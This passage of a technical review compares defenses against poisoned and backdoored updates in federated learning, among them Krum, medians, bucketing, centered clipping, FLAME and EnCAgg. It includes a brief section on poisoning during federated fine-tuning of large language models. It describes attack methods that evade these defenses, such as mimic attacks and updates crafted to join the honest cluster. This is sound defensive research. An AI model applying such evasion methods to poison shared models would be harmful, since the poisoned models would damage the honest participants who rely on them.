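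According to the paper's abstract, some rules fail on non-IID data even without attackers. That is true of Krum and the two medians, but the clustering rule stayed within two points of plain averaging. One likely reason is that honest updates scatter under Dir(0.1) instead of forming two groups. If the smaller cluster then contains only a few clients, and different ones each round, discarding it has little effect on the average. Two large, stable groups of honest clients would be a harder test.

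Uneven data hurt the clustering rule once five of the 20 clients were attackers. But the rule also collapsed on IID data when attackers sent very large updates, because it compares only directions, and one huge update in the larger cluster can ruin the average. Li, Ngai and Voigt fixed this by shortening every update to at most the median length seen so far. They tested the improved rule against attackers who sent the average honest update, reversed and multiplied by 100. With one gradient per round on CIFAR-10, it reached 81.32% accuracy on IID data and 20.06% on non-IID data. Without an attack, it had reached 76.83% on the non-IID data, so the combination of attackers and uneven data caused most of the drop.

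The original rule shows the same pattern under an attack called "A Little Is Enough", in which attackers shift each parameter by an amount within the normal variation between honest clients. The rule scored 77.48% on IID data and 10.00% on non-IID data. When honest clients differ more from each other, attackers can shift a parameter further without standing out.

Li, Ngai and Voigt also designed an attack against their own improved rule. The attackers first group the honest updates alone into two clusters and calculate the average cosine similarity between them. They then send an update that is slightly more similar than this to the larger cluster's center, so that it joins that cluster before the two honest clusters would merge. Within that limit, they point the update as far as possible from the true average. It can deviate from the larger cluster's center by about 37 degrees if the similarity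 between the honest clusters is 0.8, and by about 78 degrees if uneven data lowers the similarity to 0.2.

With one gradient per round, the improved rule tolerated up to 15% malicious clients on IID data with little loss, but training diverged at 15% on non-IID data. Divergence didn't always ruin the predictions. In one MNIST run, the model's error grew without limit while its accuracy stayed at 92%, because the correct digit usually still had the highest score.

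### Attackers who copy an honest client

Karimireddy and colleagues introduced the mimic attack, in which every malicious worker copies the update of the same honest worker. Unlike the attackers described above, these workers send only updates that an honest client would send. To do the most harm, they spend roughly the first pass over the data finding the direction in which honest updates vary most, then copy a worker whose updates lie far out in that direction.

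The test divided balanced MNIST data, sorted by digit, among 20 honest workers and then added five attackers. Plain averaging reached 92.73% accuracy, the geometric median 78.93%, the coordinate-wise median 64.27% and Krum 37.33%. On IID data, where a copy adds almost nothing new, all four scored above 90%.

Plain averaging does well because copying only changes each digit's weight in the average. With ten digits and 20 honest workers, roughly two workers hold each digit. If the five attackers copy a worker that holds 4s, seven of the 25 updates represent 4s. The weight of that digit rises from 10% to 28%, and the weight of every other digit falls to 8%. The 4s are overrepresented, but the model still learns from all ten digits.

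The same imbalance can make Krum exclude every digit except the one the attackers copy. Suppose that updates for the same digit are identical, and that updates for any two different digits are a squared distance D apart. Without attackers, Krum counts 18 neighbors for each of the 20 workers, one at distance zero and 17 at D, so every update scores 17D. Krum then picks one at random, and over many rounds it picks every digit. With five attackers, Krum again counts 18 neighbors, but an update for the digit 4 now has six at distance zero and 12 at D. It scores 12D, while every other update still scores 17D, so Krum chooses a 4 every time. In real training the distances change as the model learns, which may be why Krum reached 37% rather than 10%.

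The medians can shift abruptly in the same way. If ten honest workers are at −1 and ten at +1, the mean is 0. Five attackers who copy a worker at +1 move the mean to 0.2 but the median to +1.

No outlier test can tell an exact copy from the original, because any score that depends only on a vector's position among the others is the same for both. The server must therefore either keep all six updates or reject an honest worker along with the attackers. Checking a client's history doesn't help if the attackers keep copying the same worker, because they copy its history too.

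A server could look for duplicates instead of outliers. Honest workers train on random batches and almost never send identical vectors, so six identical updates would be suspicious, and the server could keep one and drop the rest. But attackers can add a little noise to each copy. The server would then have to penalize similar updates, which would also penalize honest clients with similar data. The attack assumes that the attackers can see an honest worker's update before they send their own. Encrypted connections would make seeing it harder, though attackers with suitable data could get a similar effect by training normally on one digit.

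The damage from copying depends heavily on the conditions. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used 17 workers, four of them malicious, and split MNIST by Dir(0.1). Under the mimic attack, the coordinate-wise median reached only 64.01% accuracy, but Krum reached 86.78% and the geometric median 96.85%. Part of the difference from Karimireddy and colleagues' results is due to scoring, since *Fixing by Mixing* reports the highest accuracy at any point in training, while Karimireddy and colleagues average over the last 150 steps. With moderate skew, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) found little difference between rules under this attack on MNIST, and the geometric median scored 93.03%.

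### Mixing the updates first

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, bucketing, keeps the existing rules but changes their inputs. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s updates, averages each bucket and passes the averages to Krum or a median.

In the example with eleven workers and s = 2, one possible shuffle gives three mixed pairs that average 0, one pair at −1, one pair at +1 and a single worker left over at −1. Given these six values, all three rules return 0, which is much closer to the true mean of −0.09 than −1 is. A different shuffle could still give a poor answer, but the server reshuffles every round, so no group of workers is ignored every time.

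Averaging inputs in buckets of s divides the variance between honest inputs by s, but it can also multiply the malicious share by s, because one attacker contaminates a whole bucket. With five attackers among 25 workers, buckets of two produce 13 averages, and the attackers can contaminate five of them, or 38%. Buckets of three produce only nine averages, so five contaminated ones would be a majority.

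Buckets of two already helped considerably in both of the earlier tests on data split by digit (accuracy in percent):

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |

Krum and the coordinate-wise median still performed much worse than plain averaging under the mimic attack. Each pair of workers has data for at most a few digits, so the pairs' averaged updates differ less than the original updates but are still far from identical.

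Allouah and colleagues object that random buckets work well only on average, and that an unlucky shuffle can make the rule perform worse. Their alternative, nearest-neighbor mixing, is deterministic. If the server is set to tolerate f malicious clients out of n, it replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the usual rule. An update far from all the others is left out of most of these averages. The server must compare every pair of updates, so computation grows with the square of the number of clients, as it does for Krum.

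The table compares the two methods, again by the highest accuracy reached in training, under the mimic attack and under whichever of five attacks did the most damage.

| Rule | Attack | Rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Mimic | 86.78 | 94.92 | 97.69 |
| Krum | Worst of five | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Mimic | 64.01 | 94.43 | 97.38 |
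| Coordinate-wise median | Worst of five | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Geometric median | Mimic | 96.85 | 97.68 | 97.17 |
| Geometric median | Worst of five | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 |

Bucketing made the geometric median's worst result worse. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, it cut accuracy from 92.01% to 39.83%, which supports the objection that the harm from contaminated buckets can outweigh the benefit of the extra similarity.

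Mixing has a cost of its own, and it falls on honest minorities. The eleven honest workers show how it grows with the number of attackers that the server prepares for:

| Expected attackers, f | Workers at −1 become | Workers at +1 become | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −1 | +0.67 | −1 |

With the cautious setting f = 5, each worker at −1 averages only the six updates at −1, so the server gets the same result as it would without mixing.

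Allouah and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They measure a rule by a number κ, where the squared error of the rule's result is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. With f attackers among n workers, mixing changes κ to at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1). This bound is lower than κ only if attackers make up less than about a ninth of the workers. With four attackers among 17, as in the table, it is 2.5 × (κ + 1), which is higher than κ, so the guarantee doesn't explain the good results in that test. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no method can remove the error completely when there are both attackers and uneven data.

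### Limiting updates instead of excluding clients

Centered clipping drops the search for a typical client. The server starts from a reference point v, usually the combined update from the previous round, and measures how far each new update is from it. It shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to exactly τ, then averages:

result = v + (1/n) × Σ (Δᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖Δᵢ − v‖)

Every client contributes something to the result, and one attacker can move it by at most τ/n in this step, however large its update. In the example with eleven workers, with v = 0 and τ = 1, no update is shortened, so the result is the exact mean.

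In the tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, centered clipping scored 98.78% without attackers and 91.53% under the mimic attack, close to plain averaging both times. One would expect this, because copies of honest updates are not unusually long, so clipping has much the same effect as averaging, and copies do little harm to an average.

τ is hard to choose. A radius that is too large lets big malicious updates through, while one that is too small shrinks the contribution of honest clients with unusual data. If an honest minority's update is 10 away from v and τ is 2, the update keeps only a fifth of its influence. The right value depends on how much honest updates differ, which the server doesn't know and which changes during training. Karimireddy and colleagues used a fixed formula and left automatic tuning as an open problem.

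Li, Ngai and Voigt report less encouraging results for centered clipping. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to 10% or less on both IID and non-IID data when attackers reversed the average update and enlarged it a hundredfold. With one gradient per round on non-IID data, it reached only 53.44% without attackers, while plain averaging reached 81.15%. The 53.44% may reflect one unstable run, since centered clipping reached 80.23% on the same data under a mild attack.

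### What exclusion costs the excluded

All these accuracies describe the model as a whole. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured how robust rules affect individual hospitals, using the real division of three medical datasets instead of an artificial split. In one part of the study, every hospital was honest, but the server still defended itself as if one were an attacker.

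One dataset contains images of skin lesions from six centers. Accuracies are percentages averaged over lesion types, so that common types don't dominate. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several low-scoring updates, here five of the six.

| Rule | All test images | Worst-served center |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 49.6 | 43.8 |
| Centered clipping | 49.4 | 43.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0 | 36.8 |
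| Coordinate-wise median | 44.3 | 37.1 |
| Geometric median | 44.2 | 37.8 |
| Krum | 23.2 | 17.7 |

Multi-Krum is only 1.6 points below plain averaging in the first column, but the worst-served center lost 7 points. The rule had to reject one center in every round, and it always rejected the same one, which held almost a tenth of the training images.

Honest clients in the minority can hold most of the data. The largest center held 53.4% of the training images, yet Krum never chose its update, and the two medians reduced its influence to less than half of an equal share. Its updates were unlike the others, and these rules take no account of how many patients each client has. In a heart disease dataset, by contrast, the hospital that lost the most influence was also the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients. Malkani found that the medians and centered clipping consistently gave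 less influence to hospitals with more distant updates, whatever their size.

A model can improve even when an unusual hospital has less influence on it. On the heart data, the coordinate-wise median raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 72.8% and accuracy for the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%.

Weighting a median by patient count can give one hospital complete control of the combined update. A weighted median returns the value at which the running total of weights reaches half. In the skin data, the largest center had 53.4% of the weight, so the median was always that center's value. The second-largest center had no influence, and accuracy on its patients was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging.

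Malkani also trained models without each hospital in turn and tested them on the missing hospital's patients. Leaving a hospital out lowered accuracy on its patients by up to 34.4 points on the heart data and up to 42 points on the skin data. These are the largest drops for any combination of hospital and rule, and the models were simple. Under the weighted median, however, leaving out any of the five smaller skin centers lowered accuracy on its patients by at most 0.7 points, because these centers were already contributing almost nothing to the model.

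Bucketing helps little with groups this small. With four hospitals, buckets of two leave only two averages, and a single attacker contaminates one of them. Six hospitals give three averages, which is enough to withstand one attacker but not two.

In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted which honest clients a defense rejects when there are attackers. They studied a form of training meant to help clients that the model serves badly. Each client multiplies its update by its own error, so a higher error makes the update longer and gives the client more influence. A defense that rejects the longest updates therefore tends to reject the clients this training is meant to help.

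They tested one such filter on four datasets, with ten honest clients and four attackers in each round. Across seven attacks, it rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the highest-error fifth of honest updates and caught only 61% to 69% of the malicious ones. When the filter always rejected four updates per round, it removed about 15% of all honest updates on CIFAR-10 but 35% of those with the highest error. In the worst case, an attack on MNIST, it removed 92% of the highest-error honest updates.

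Sun and colleagues' own defense, which checks updates against a small set of trusted, labeled examples, rejected at most 10% of the high-error submissions on average. But it also requires the expected number of attackers as an input. In an MNIST test, they kept that input at four while reducing the real number of attackers from four to zero. Accuracy barely changed, but the defense rejected honest clients in place of the missing attackers. In the worst case, the share of honest clients' intended influence that remained after screening fell from 84% to 61%.

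## FLAME and the rule that the honest cluster holds half the clients

FLAME needs neither the number of clusters nor the expected number of attackers. It groups clients with HDBSCAN and accepts only a cluster that holds more than half of them. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues designed this rule for attackers who plant a varying number of backdoors, and it handles them well. It works less well when honest clients form several groups. If none of these groups holds more than half the clients, FLAME has to combine groups, and it may combine the wrong ones.

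### How FLAME picks its cluster

With n clients in a round, the server does the following:

1. It calculates the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of clients.
2. HDBSCAN links the closest pair, then the next closest, and so on. Linked clients form groups, and groups merge until everyone is in one.
3. Every group with at least n/2 + 1 members along the way is a candidate. HDBSCAN scores the candidates by how long they persist and how many clients they cover, and keeps the best one.
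4. The server treats everyone outside this cluster as an outlier and leaves them out of the average.

With 100 clients, a candidate needs at least 51 members. Two separate groups can't both have 51, so each candidate lies inside the next larger one. The score only decides which candidate becomes the final cluster, and every choice includes all the clients in the smallest candidate.

FLAME's rule can never produce more than one cluster, so anyone who implements it with scikit-learn's *HDBSCAN* has to turn on the option that permits a single cluster, which is off by default.

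FLAME also turns off most of HDBSCAN's sensitivity to density. Normally, the algorithm treats a client in a sparse region as further from its neighbors than it is. According to the hdbscan library's documentation, it raises short distances to the radius a client needs to reach a set number of neighbors. FLAME sets that number to one, so the radius is the distance to the client's nearest neighbor. No other client is closer than that, so no distance changes. A chain of clients, each close to the next, can therefore connect two groups that are far apart.

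The formula in the FLAME paper compares complete local models, although the text refers to updates. This makes all the distances much smaller, because the models share most of their parameters' values. If the updates have similar lengths, comparing models instead of updates makes little difference to which clients are closest.

We can apply FLAME to the earlier example of twenty clients on a line by using ordinary distances instead of angles. FLAME needs a cluster of at least 11 clients, and the twelve honest clients at 0 form one. It discards the three attackers at 3, all of whom k-means had kept, so the TPR rises from 0% to 100%. The TNR stays at 71% because FLAME also discards the five honest clients at 10 as outliers.

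### What the rule still assumes

Decoys can defeat a two-cluster detector such as Auror, but they don't help attackers against FLAME, because the decoys and the backdoored models are both outside the majority cluster. Nguyen and colleagues split 40 malicious clients out of 100 among up to eight backdoors, and backdoor accuracy was 0% every time.

Under this rule, splitting into small groups weakens attackers and honest clients alike. Nguyen and colleagues write that FLAME makes no specific assumption about how client data is distributed. Their argument concerns the attackers, whose models may follow any distribution. They also allow honest models to follow several distributions, but they don't discuss what happens if these form several dense regions. An honest client outside the chosen region is an outlier by definition. FLAME drops the fixed-count assumption but keeps the single-cluster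 and honest-majority assumptions.

*Fedward* (2023), a later defense, raises the related objection that the half-size setting keeps the same assumption about the attack and gives no clear criterion for which models are malicious. In particular, the setting puts no limit on the distance between members of the cluster.

### Ten honest groups and thirty attackers

This example is not in the FLAME paper, but it follows from the rule. Suppose 70 of 100 clients are honest and form ten groups of seven, while the 30 attackers send similar updates. No group has the 51 members a cluster needs. A purely honest cluster would take eight honest groups, since seven have only 49 members, but the attackers need just three honest groups to reach 51.

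| Cluster | Members | TPR | TNR | Attackers' share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight honest groups | 56 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| The attackers and three honest groups | 51 | 0% | 30% | 59% |

The distances determine which cluster forms. If the attackers are closer to three honest groups than the honest groups are to each other, the cluster in the second row forms first, and every larger candidate cluster also contains the attackers. Attackers with examples of many classes could well be that close, since their updates may overlap with those of several specialist groups.

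FLAME's rule can fail even when the honest clients form only three groups. In the earlier example, there are 30 attackers and honest groups of 25, 24 and 21. FLAME would not accept the 30 attackers alone, as a detector that keeps the largest cluster would. But the two largest honest groups have only 49 members between them, so an honest cluster must include all three groups to be accepted, while the attackers only have to be clustered with any one of them.

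The half-size rule limits the attackers' influence. The cluster has at least n/2 + 1 members, so the attackers' share of the average can't exceed about twice their share of the clients. If fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious, the attackers remain a minority of the cluster even in the worst case.

The rule also limits how many honest clients the server can discard, but the limit is high. With 100 honest clients and no attackers, the server may discard up to 49. If the clients form two distant groups of 60 and 40, the server discards the group of 40. It discards nobody if the groups have 50 clients each, because neither is large enough on its own and HDBSCAN has to join them.

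### How common the largest honest group must be

A more general condition shows how quickly the advantage of an honest majority disappears. Let ε be the malicious share of all clients, and suppose the attackers form one cluster. Let p be the largest honest subpopulation's share of the honest clients. That subpopulation makes up p(1 − ε) of all clients, so it is larger than the malicious cluster only if

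p(1 − ε) > ε, which means ε < p/(1 + p)

For a detector that keeps the largest cluster, this is the most it can tolerate. FLAME asks for more. For one honest subpopulation to fill the cluster without help, it must hold over half of all clients:

p(1 − ε) > ½, which means ε < 1 − 1/(2p)

| Largest group's share of honest clients, p | Malicious share at which attackers match the largest honest group | Malicious share at which the honest group falls to half of all clients |
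|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 4/9 | 3/8 |
| 0.6 | 3/8 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1/6 | Always below half |
| 0.1 | 1/11 | Always below half |

If the honest clients form ten equal groups, the attackers outnumber each group once they make up more than one eleventh of all clients. The 30% in the example is more than three times that share.

FLAME can still work beyond the values in the last column, but the result then depends on which groups happen to be close together, which the server cannot control. If all the honest groups are closer to each other than to the attackers, FLAME can still keep a purely honest cluster at p = 0.1. But the honest groups then behave like one large, loose cluster, as the single-cluster assumption requires.

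### Rounds with too few honest clients

FLAME applies its rule to each round separately, so it is vulnerable in any round where attackers happen to outnumber honest clients. Such rounds are more common when the server samples fewer clients per round.

Suppose 30% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients per round. FLAME then needs a cluster of six. The chance of drawing six or more attackers is a binomial sum of the kind that Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, use for rounds with few participants:

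Σ C(10, i) × 0.3ⁱ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 6 to 10, which is 0.047

| Attackers among the ten | Share of rounds | What FLAME can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 85.0% | Form an honest cluster, if enough honest clients are alike |
| 5 | 10.3% | Only form clusters with at least one attacker |
| 6 to 10 | 4.7% | Form a cluster of attackers alone |

Attackers have a majority in about one round in 21, so the chance of at least one such round in 100 is over 99%. With a population of only 100 clients, the rate falls slightly to about one round in 26 (3.9%), because each attacker drawn leaves fewer attackers to draw.

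Uneven data makes the problem with small draws much worse. If the honest clients form two equal groups, each is 35% of the population, and either group supplies six or more of the ten clients in only 19% of rounds combined. In 76% of rounds no group, honest or malicious, reaches six, so FLAME can form a cluster only by mixing groups.

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with varying numbers of participants, and it removed the backdoor in every round. But their test could not produce a malicious majority, because they drew 60 to 90 clients per round from a population of 100 with 25 attackers. Even if all 25 were in a round of 60, they would make up only 42% of it.

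*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how many clients a server should draw per round to keep attackers below half in every round with a chosen probability. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the server should draw 26 clients per round if 10% are malicious and 143 if 30% are. The formula is conservative, but drawing far fewer clients is risky. In a test with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 per round. That test used nearest-neighbor mixing and a trimmed mean (an average that leaves out extreme values) instead of FLAME, but any rule that needs an honest majority has the same problem.

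### Reading FLAME's detection rates

The "TPR" that Nguyen and colleagues report for FLAME's filter is, as in their Auror results, the share of flagged clients that are malicious. Their "TNR" also differs from the usual one: it is the share of kept clients that are honest. Statisticians call these the positive and negative predictive values. Take the earlier example in which a detector flagged 27 of 30 attackers and 30 of 70 honest clients:

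| | Usual definition | FLAME's formula |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 27/30, or 90% | 27/57, or 47% |
| TNR | 40/70, or 57% | 40/43, or 93% |

The same detector seems to be good at catching attackers by one definition, and good at sparing honest clients by the other. The published rates for FLAME's filter under the constrain-and-scale attack need the same care. In percent, they are:

| Dataset | Flagged clients that were malicious | Kept clients that were honest |
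|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 86.2 |
| IoT-Traffic | 59.5 | 100 |

By the paper's formulas, the Reddit row means that FLAME kept no attackers, but almost four in five of the clients it discarded were honest. For instance, 10 attackers among 45 discarded clients would give 22.2%. By the usual definitions, the same row would mean that FLAME missed most of the attackers and kept every honest client.

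This follows naturally from a rule that can discard up to half the clients even when attackers are few. The filter was more accurate when there were more attackers. In the test with several backdoors, where 40 of 100 clients were malicious, the rates were 95.2% and 100%. The 100% rate means that FLAME flagged all 40 attackers, and since 40/42 is 95.2%, it discarded only two honest clients with them.

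However, the formulas don't fit every figure in the paper. When exactly half the clients were malicious, FLAME accepted every client, as expected if neither half could reach n/2 + 1 alone. Nguyen and colleagues report a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 100% for this case, which match the usual definitions of those rates. Their own formula would give a TNR of 50%, since half of the accepted clients were malicious. It is therefore unsafe to compare any of these rates with those in other papers without checking what they measure.

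### Noise takes over when the filter fails

Nguyen and colleagues never meant the filter to catch every attacker, and FLAME has two more steps. If an accepted update is longer than the median length of all the updates in the round, the server shortens it to that median. After averaging, the server adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the median, which is meant to blur whatever remains of a backdoor. As long as most clients are honest, the median lies within the range of honest lengths, even if the honest updates point in different directions. These steps therefore depend less than the filter does on honest updates forming a single cluster.

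In a test on the IoT-Traffic data with 40 attackers among 100 clients, a server that only added noise needed a standard deviation of 0.10 to bring backdoor accuracy to 0%, and main-task accuracy fell to 54.2%. When the server first filtered and shortened the updates, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and main-task accuracy stayed at 100%.

To test the effect of uneven data, Nguyen and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 clients into ten groups, one for each class. They gave every client a fixed fraction of images from its group's class and drew the rest at random. The data ranged from IID at a fraction of 0% to a single class per client at 100%.

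The filter identified the poisoned models under mild skew but not under very strong skew. Backdoor accuracy still stayed at 0% at every level. FLAME had added more noise, and main-task accuracy fell only from 91.9% at a fraction of 60% to 91.0% at 100%. A second attack, tested with Dirichlet splits, also failed at every value of α.

This is good evidence that the noise can stop these backdoors without the filter's help, but much weaker evidence that uneven data does little harm to honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the small drop in accuracy to measuring it in a round when the shared model had almost finished training. A model that has already learned ten classes won't forget three of them in one round. If a filter excluded three of the ten groups from the start, and nobody else held their classes, the model could never exceed 70% on a balanced test set, and adding noise wouldn't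 replace the missing honest updates.

A test without attackers gives some evidence of how much FLAME slows training. On IoT data for six types of device, training with FLAME took an average of 1.67 extra rounds, and at most four, to come within 1% of the accuracy reached without it. But each model was for one type of device, so its clients all had traffic from similar machines and were unlikely to form separate honest subpopulations.

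Nguyen and colleagues also tested a case in which 80 of 200 clients were attackers who adjusted their models to close the gap between the honest and malicious groups.

| | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 100% | 91.98% | 0% | 33.04% |
| All of FLAME | 0% | 100% | 5.68% | 33.33% |

Both definitions lead to the same result here. On its own, the filter discarded about 80 of the 120 honest clients and no attackers. Attackers made up 40% of all clients but about two thirds of the cluster it kept, so using the filter was worse than using none. This can also happen when the data is evenly distributed, because a chain of similar models is enough to join two groups.

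The complete system still stopped the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues explain that attackers who stay close to the honest models have less effect, which the noise can average out. That explanation is plausible for this attack, but it means the 0% is weak evidence that the half-size rule worked.

### Later systems with the same rule

CLIP-Fed, introduced in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), keeps FLAME's rule but replaces the noise with retraining. It reduces each client's model to fewer dimensions, runs HDBSCAN and requires the cluster to hold at least half the clients. Gai, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious models may remain in the cluster, so after averaging, the server retrains the shared model on generated images with the help of CLIP, a model that links images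 to text. This retraining needs no client data.

On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was between 0.90% and 2.77% across three levels of skew, compared with over 95% without a defense. Main-task accuracy fell from 82.41% to 78.23% as the skew increased. Gai and colleagues attribute the stable defense to the repair, which doesn't depend on the clustering, and say uneven data mainly affects the filter. They tested versions without each part of the repair, but none without the filter, so it is unclear how much the half-size rule contributed.

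FedGraph applies the rule to something other than the updates. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, studied clients that jointly fine-tune a large language model. They found that malicious updates were tightly grouped because the attackers shared a goal, while honest updates were scattered. A search for the densest group of updates would then tend to find the attackers. (FLAME's filter did badly in their tests, catching 16% of the attackers and flagging half of the honest clients.)

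FedGraph links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between other clients, and how close it is to all the others in the network. HDBSCAN then clusters the clients by these numbers, again with a minimum cluster size of n/2 + 1. Honest clients with dissimilar updates have few links, so their numbers can still be similar.

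With ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and moderately uneven data, FedGraph caught 95.5% of the attackers and flagged 2.33% of the honest clients. With more uneven data, Dir(0.1), it caught 85.25% of the attackers and flagged 5% of the honest clients. Under one of the five attacks at that level of skew, it caught only 56.25% of the attackers and flagged 15% of the honest clients.

FedGraph still needs honest clients to resemble one another, but now in how isolated they are. Suppose four attackers are all linked to each other, four honest clients with similar data are linked in the same way, and two other honest clients have no links. The two groups of four have identical descriptions, so they form one cluster of eight. This is more than the six clients the rule requires, so FedGraph keeps all four attackers and discards the two isolated honest clients.

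## Choosing a distance threshold when honest groups differ in density

FLAME sets a minimum cluster size instead of a number of clusters. Detectors based on DBSCAN set a distance threshold, and a threshold that suits a tight honest group is too short for a loose one.

### The two settings of DBSCAN

*A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996) introduced DBSCAN, which takes a radius and a minimum number of points within it. When the points are client updates, an update is core if at least that many updates, including itself, lie within the radius. Core updates within the radius of each other share a cluster.

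*Fedward* describes the radius as a bound on benign updates, but the radius limits only the distance between neighboring updates, not the width of the whole cluster.

Suppose eight honest clients are at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, and four honest clients with unusual data are at 20, 23, 26 and 29. Three malicious clients are at 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4. With a minimum of three points, DBSCAN gives these results:

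| Radius | Honest majority | Malicious clients | Honest minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to just under 1 | Noise | Cluster | Noise |
| 1 to just under 3 | Cluster | Cluster | Noise |
| 3 to just under 9.6 | In one cluster with the attackers | In one cluster with the majority | Cluster |
| 9.6 or more | All in one cluster | All in one cluster | All in one cluster |

No radius separates the three groups. At radius 1, a detector that keeps the largest cluster has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 8/12, or 67%. At radius 3, the minority forms a cluster, but the attackers join the majority, so the detector's TPR falls to 0% and its TNR stays at 67%.

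The radius has to be at least the spacing of the loosest honest group and smaller than the gap between the attackers and the nearest honest client. Here both distances are 3, so no radius works. If the attackers started at 11 instead of 10, any radius from 3 to just under 4 would work. But attackers can choose their positions, and to avoid being separated they only have to stay within 3 of the majority. A looser honest minority requires a larger radius, which lets attackers move farther from the majority without being detected.

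Raising the minimum to four points turns the attackers into noise for any radius from 2 to just under 3. The honest minority is also noise at those radii, and now needs a radius of 6 to form a cluster.

Ester and colleagues knew that nearby clusters of different density could merge, and suggested running DBSCAN again on a merged cluster with a higher minimum number of points. In the example, a second run at radius 3 with a minimum of six keeps all eight majority clients and labels the attackers as noise. With a minimum of five, one attacker stays in the cluster. The same second run would break up the honest minority, so the server would have to know which cluster to run it on.

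### How analysts usually choose the radius

In the original method for choosing a radius, the computer plots the points in order of distance to their fourth-nearest neighbor, and the user judges by eye where the curve flattens. Alternatively, the user estimates what share of the points is noise, and the computer proposes a radius.

With a minimum of three points, the corresponding distance is to the second-nearest neighbor. It is 0.2 to 0.4 for the attackers, 1 to 2 for the honest majority and 3 to 6 for the honest minority. If the server correctly guesses that 20% of the clients are malicious and enters this as the share of noise, the method sets aside the three largest distances, which all belong to honest clients. It then proposes the next largest, 3, which is the radius at which the attackers join the majority.

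*DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* (Schubert, Sander and colleagues, 2017) describes the radius as harder to set than the minimum number of points, especially in high dimensions, where distances become more alike. One rule of thumb it cites sets the minimum number of points to twice the number of dimensions. For a model with a million parameters, the minimum would be two million clients, so a detector that followed the rule would first have to reduce the updates to a few dimensions.

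They also warn that the radius may be too large if the biggest cluster holds more than 20% to 50% of all clustered points. But that is the intended result for a detector that assumes an honest majority. In the example, the biggest cluster at radius 1 holds eight of the 11 clustered clients, or 73%. An analyst who followed the warning would try a smaller radius, but below 1 the only cluster left is the attackers'.

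### EnCAgg: a radius taken from known honest clients

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, let the radius change from round to round. Their server knows that a few clients, at least two, are honest, and uses the distances between them as a yardstick:

1. The server reduces all gradients to the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It measures the distance between every pair of known honest clients and sorts these distances. The radius is the one at rank r × (number of pairs), rounded up, with r = 0.2. Five known clients form ten pairs, so the radius is the second-smallest distance.
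3. It runs DBSCAN with a minimum of five points and picks the cluster that contains the two clients whose distance became the radius. If those two are noise, it picks the cluster whose center is closest to them.
4. Within that cluster, it keeps only clients within three radii of a known honest client. This stops attackers from forming a chain that leads away from the honest clients. It also keeps the noise for now, because some of it may be honest.
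5. A small neural network generates artificial gradients near the edge of the cluster, as bridges to scattered honest clients. The server runs DBSCAN again, discards whatever is still outside the cluster and averages the real gradients inside it.

This removes the need for an honest majority, since the known clients identify the honest cluster whatever its size. It also adapts to gradients that shrink as training goes on, which a fixed radius can't do. But the server still keeps only one cluster, so the result depends on which honest clients it happens to know. Applied to the 15 clients on a line, again with a minimum of three points, the method gives:

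| Positions of known honest clients | Radius | Clients kept | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 6 | 2 | Honest majority | 100% | 67% |
| 3 and 23 | 20 | Everyone | 0% | 100% |
| 2, 4, 23 and 26 | 3 | Honest minority | 100% | 33% |

In the first row, the bridges can't recover the honest minority because its nearest member is 14 away from any known client, and the limit of three radii is 6. In the last row, the known clients include two from each honest group. The second-smallest distance is the one between 23 and 26, so the server treats their cluster as the honest one and discards the majority.

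The method therefore needs known clients whose data resembles that of all the other honest clients. A server that can't see the data can't check this directly.

### Tightly clustered or dispersed?

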